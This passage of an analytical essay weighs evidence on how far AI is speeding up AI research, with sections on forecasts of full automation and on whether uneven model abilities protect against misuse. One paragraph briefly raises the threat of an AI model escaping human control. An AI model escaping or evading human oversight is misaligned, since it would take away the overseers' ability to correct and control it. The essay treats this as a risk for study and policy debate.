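Both companies could be right, because AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up the whole project much if researchers then wait for experiments or spend the time they save on checking. Google tracks acceleration and automation separately because, although they would probably appear together, either could raise some of the risks without the other. Naam noted that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew far more than the number of experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that speed up research but remain uneven.

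Google's public position soon became less clear. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, so its view may have changed with newer models. But the interview gave no figures, which makes it weaker evidence than a safety report, and Google has a commercial reason to emphasise its speed.

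Given METR's estimate, a substantial speed-up at Anthropic is likely, but its exact size and AI's share of it are not well established. Applying the figure to the whole industry would be a mistake.

### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the possible feedback loop into three stages. More capable models do more research work. That work adds to the total research effort, which also needs computing power, and this effort then produces more capable models.

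Davidson thinks METR's findings support the first stage strongly, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in research work. They also count against the view that extra work is useless without more computing power, since progress roughly doubled without faster growth in that power. A shortage of chips for experiments could still slow the second stage later. The evidence for the third stage improved only slightly. Davidson considers an accelerating loop more likely than before but far from certain, and expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without such a loop.

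In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that AI was speeding progress up to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI and do better than the best human team, unless developers deliberately slow down.

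METR's report influenced that forecast more than any other evidence did, so the forecast doesn't independently confirm the report. Erdil expects full automation around 2040 and puts the chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts that chance above 50%.

AI could double the pace of research by helping human researchers and still make no progress without them. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) points out that removing all human workers has always stopped a sector's output completely, however good its machines were. She would call AI research fully automated only if the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed.

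### Does unevenness protect people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent actors. The paper argues that ability does not automatically bring power, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor decisions before anyone trusted it with major ones. The great effort needed to check AI models' office work in 2025 supports this argument.

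But criminals don't need an institution's approval to use AI, and some users give a system money or access before it has proved reliable. AI companies can also use a new model in their own laboratories immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that faster research still produces only software, which hospitals, banks and armies must then decide to use. That answer is strongest for physical force and weakest for hacking, because a hacker can use the software without the victim's agreement.

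Morris and colleagues warn that a few strong skills could transform society long before AI matches people at everything. For example, a sudden gain in finding software flaws could endanger power grids before their operators had fixed the flaws. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher whose work they cite, also worries that particular strengths can become dangerous before AI is generally competent. Morris and colleagues also raise the best objection, which is that complex attacks seldom depend on one skill, and that a very uneven model is probably less likely to escape human control because it needs people to fill its gaps.

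Others expect people to fill those gaps readily, as they did in the crimes of 2025. This is persuasive when the missing step is common or easy to pay for, such as opening a bank account or renting a server. It is less persuasive when the step takes rare practical skill, like the laboratory work the novices struggled with. Each extra person can also refuse, make mistakes or report the plan to the police.

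The uneven capabilities of 2025's models therefore gave good protection against a model acting alone, some against unskilled people using one, and little against skilled people. They protected least in AI research, where skilled people were available, results could be checked automatically, and failures could stay private.

That protection can also disappear without models improving at their strongest skills. In the five-step example, raising the success rate on the weak step from 20% to 90% raises a lone model's chance of completing all five steps from 16% to 73%, even though its other four scores stay the same. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking a model's general minimum level as well as its peaks, since a higher minimum may be the first sign that it can carry out a complex plan.
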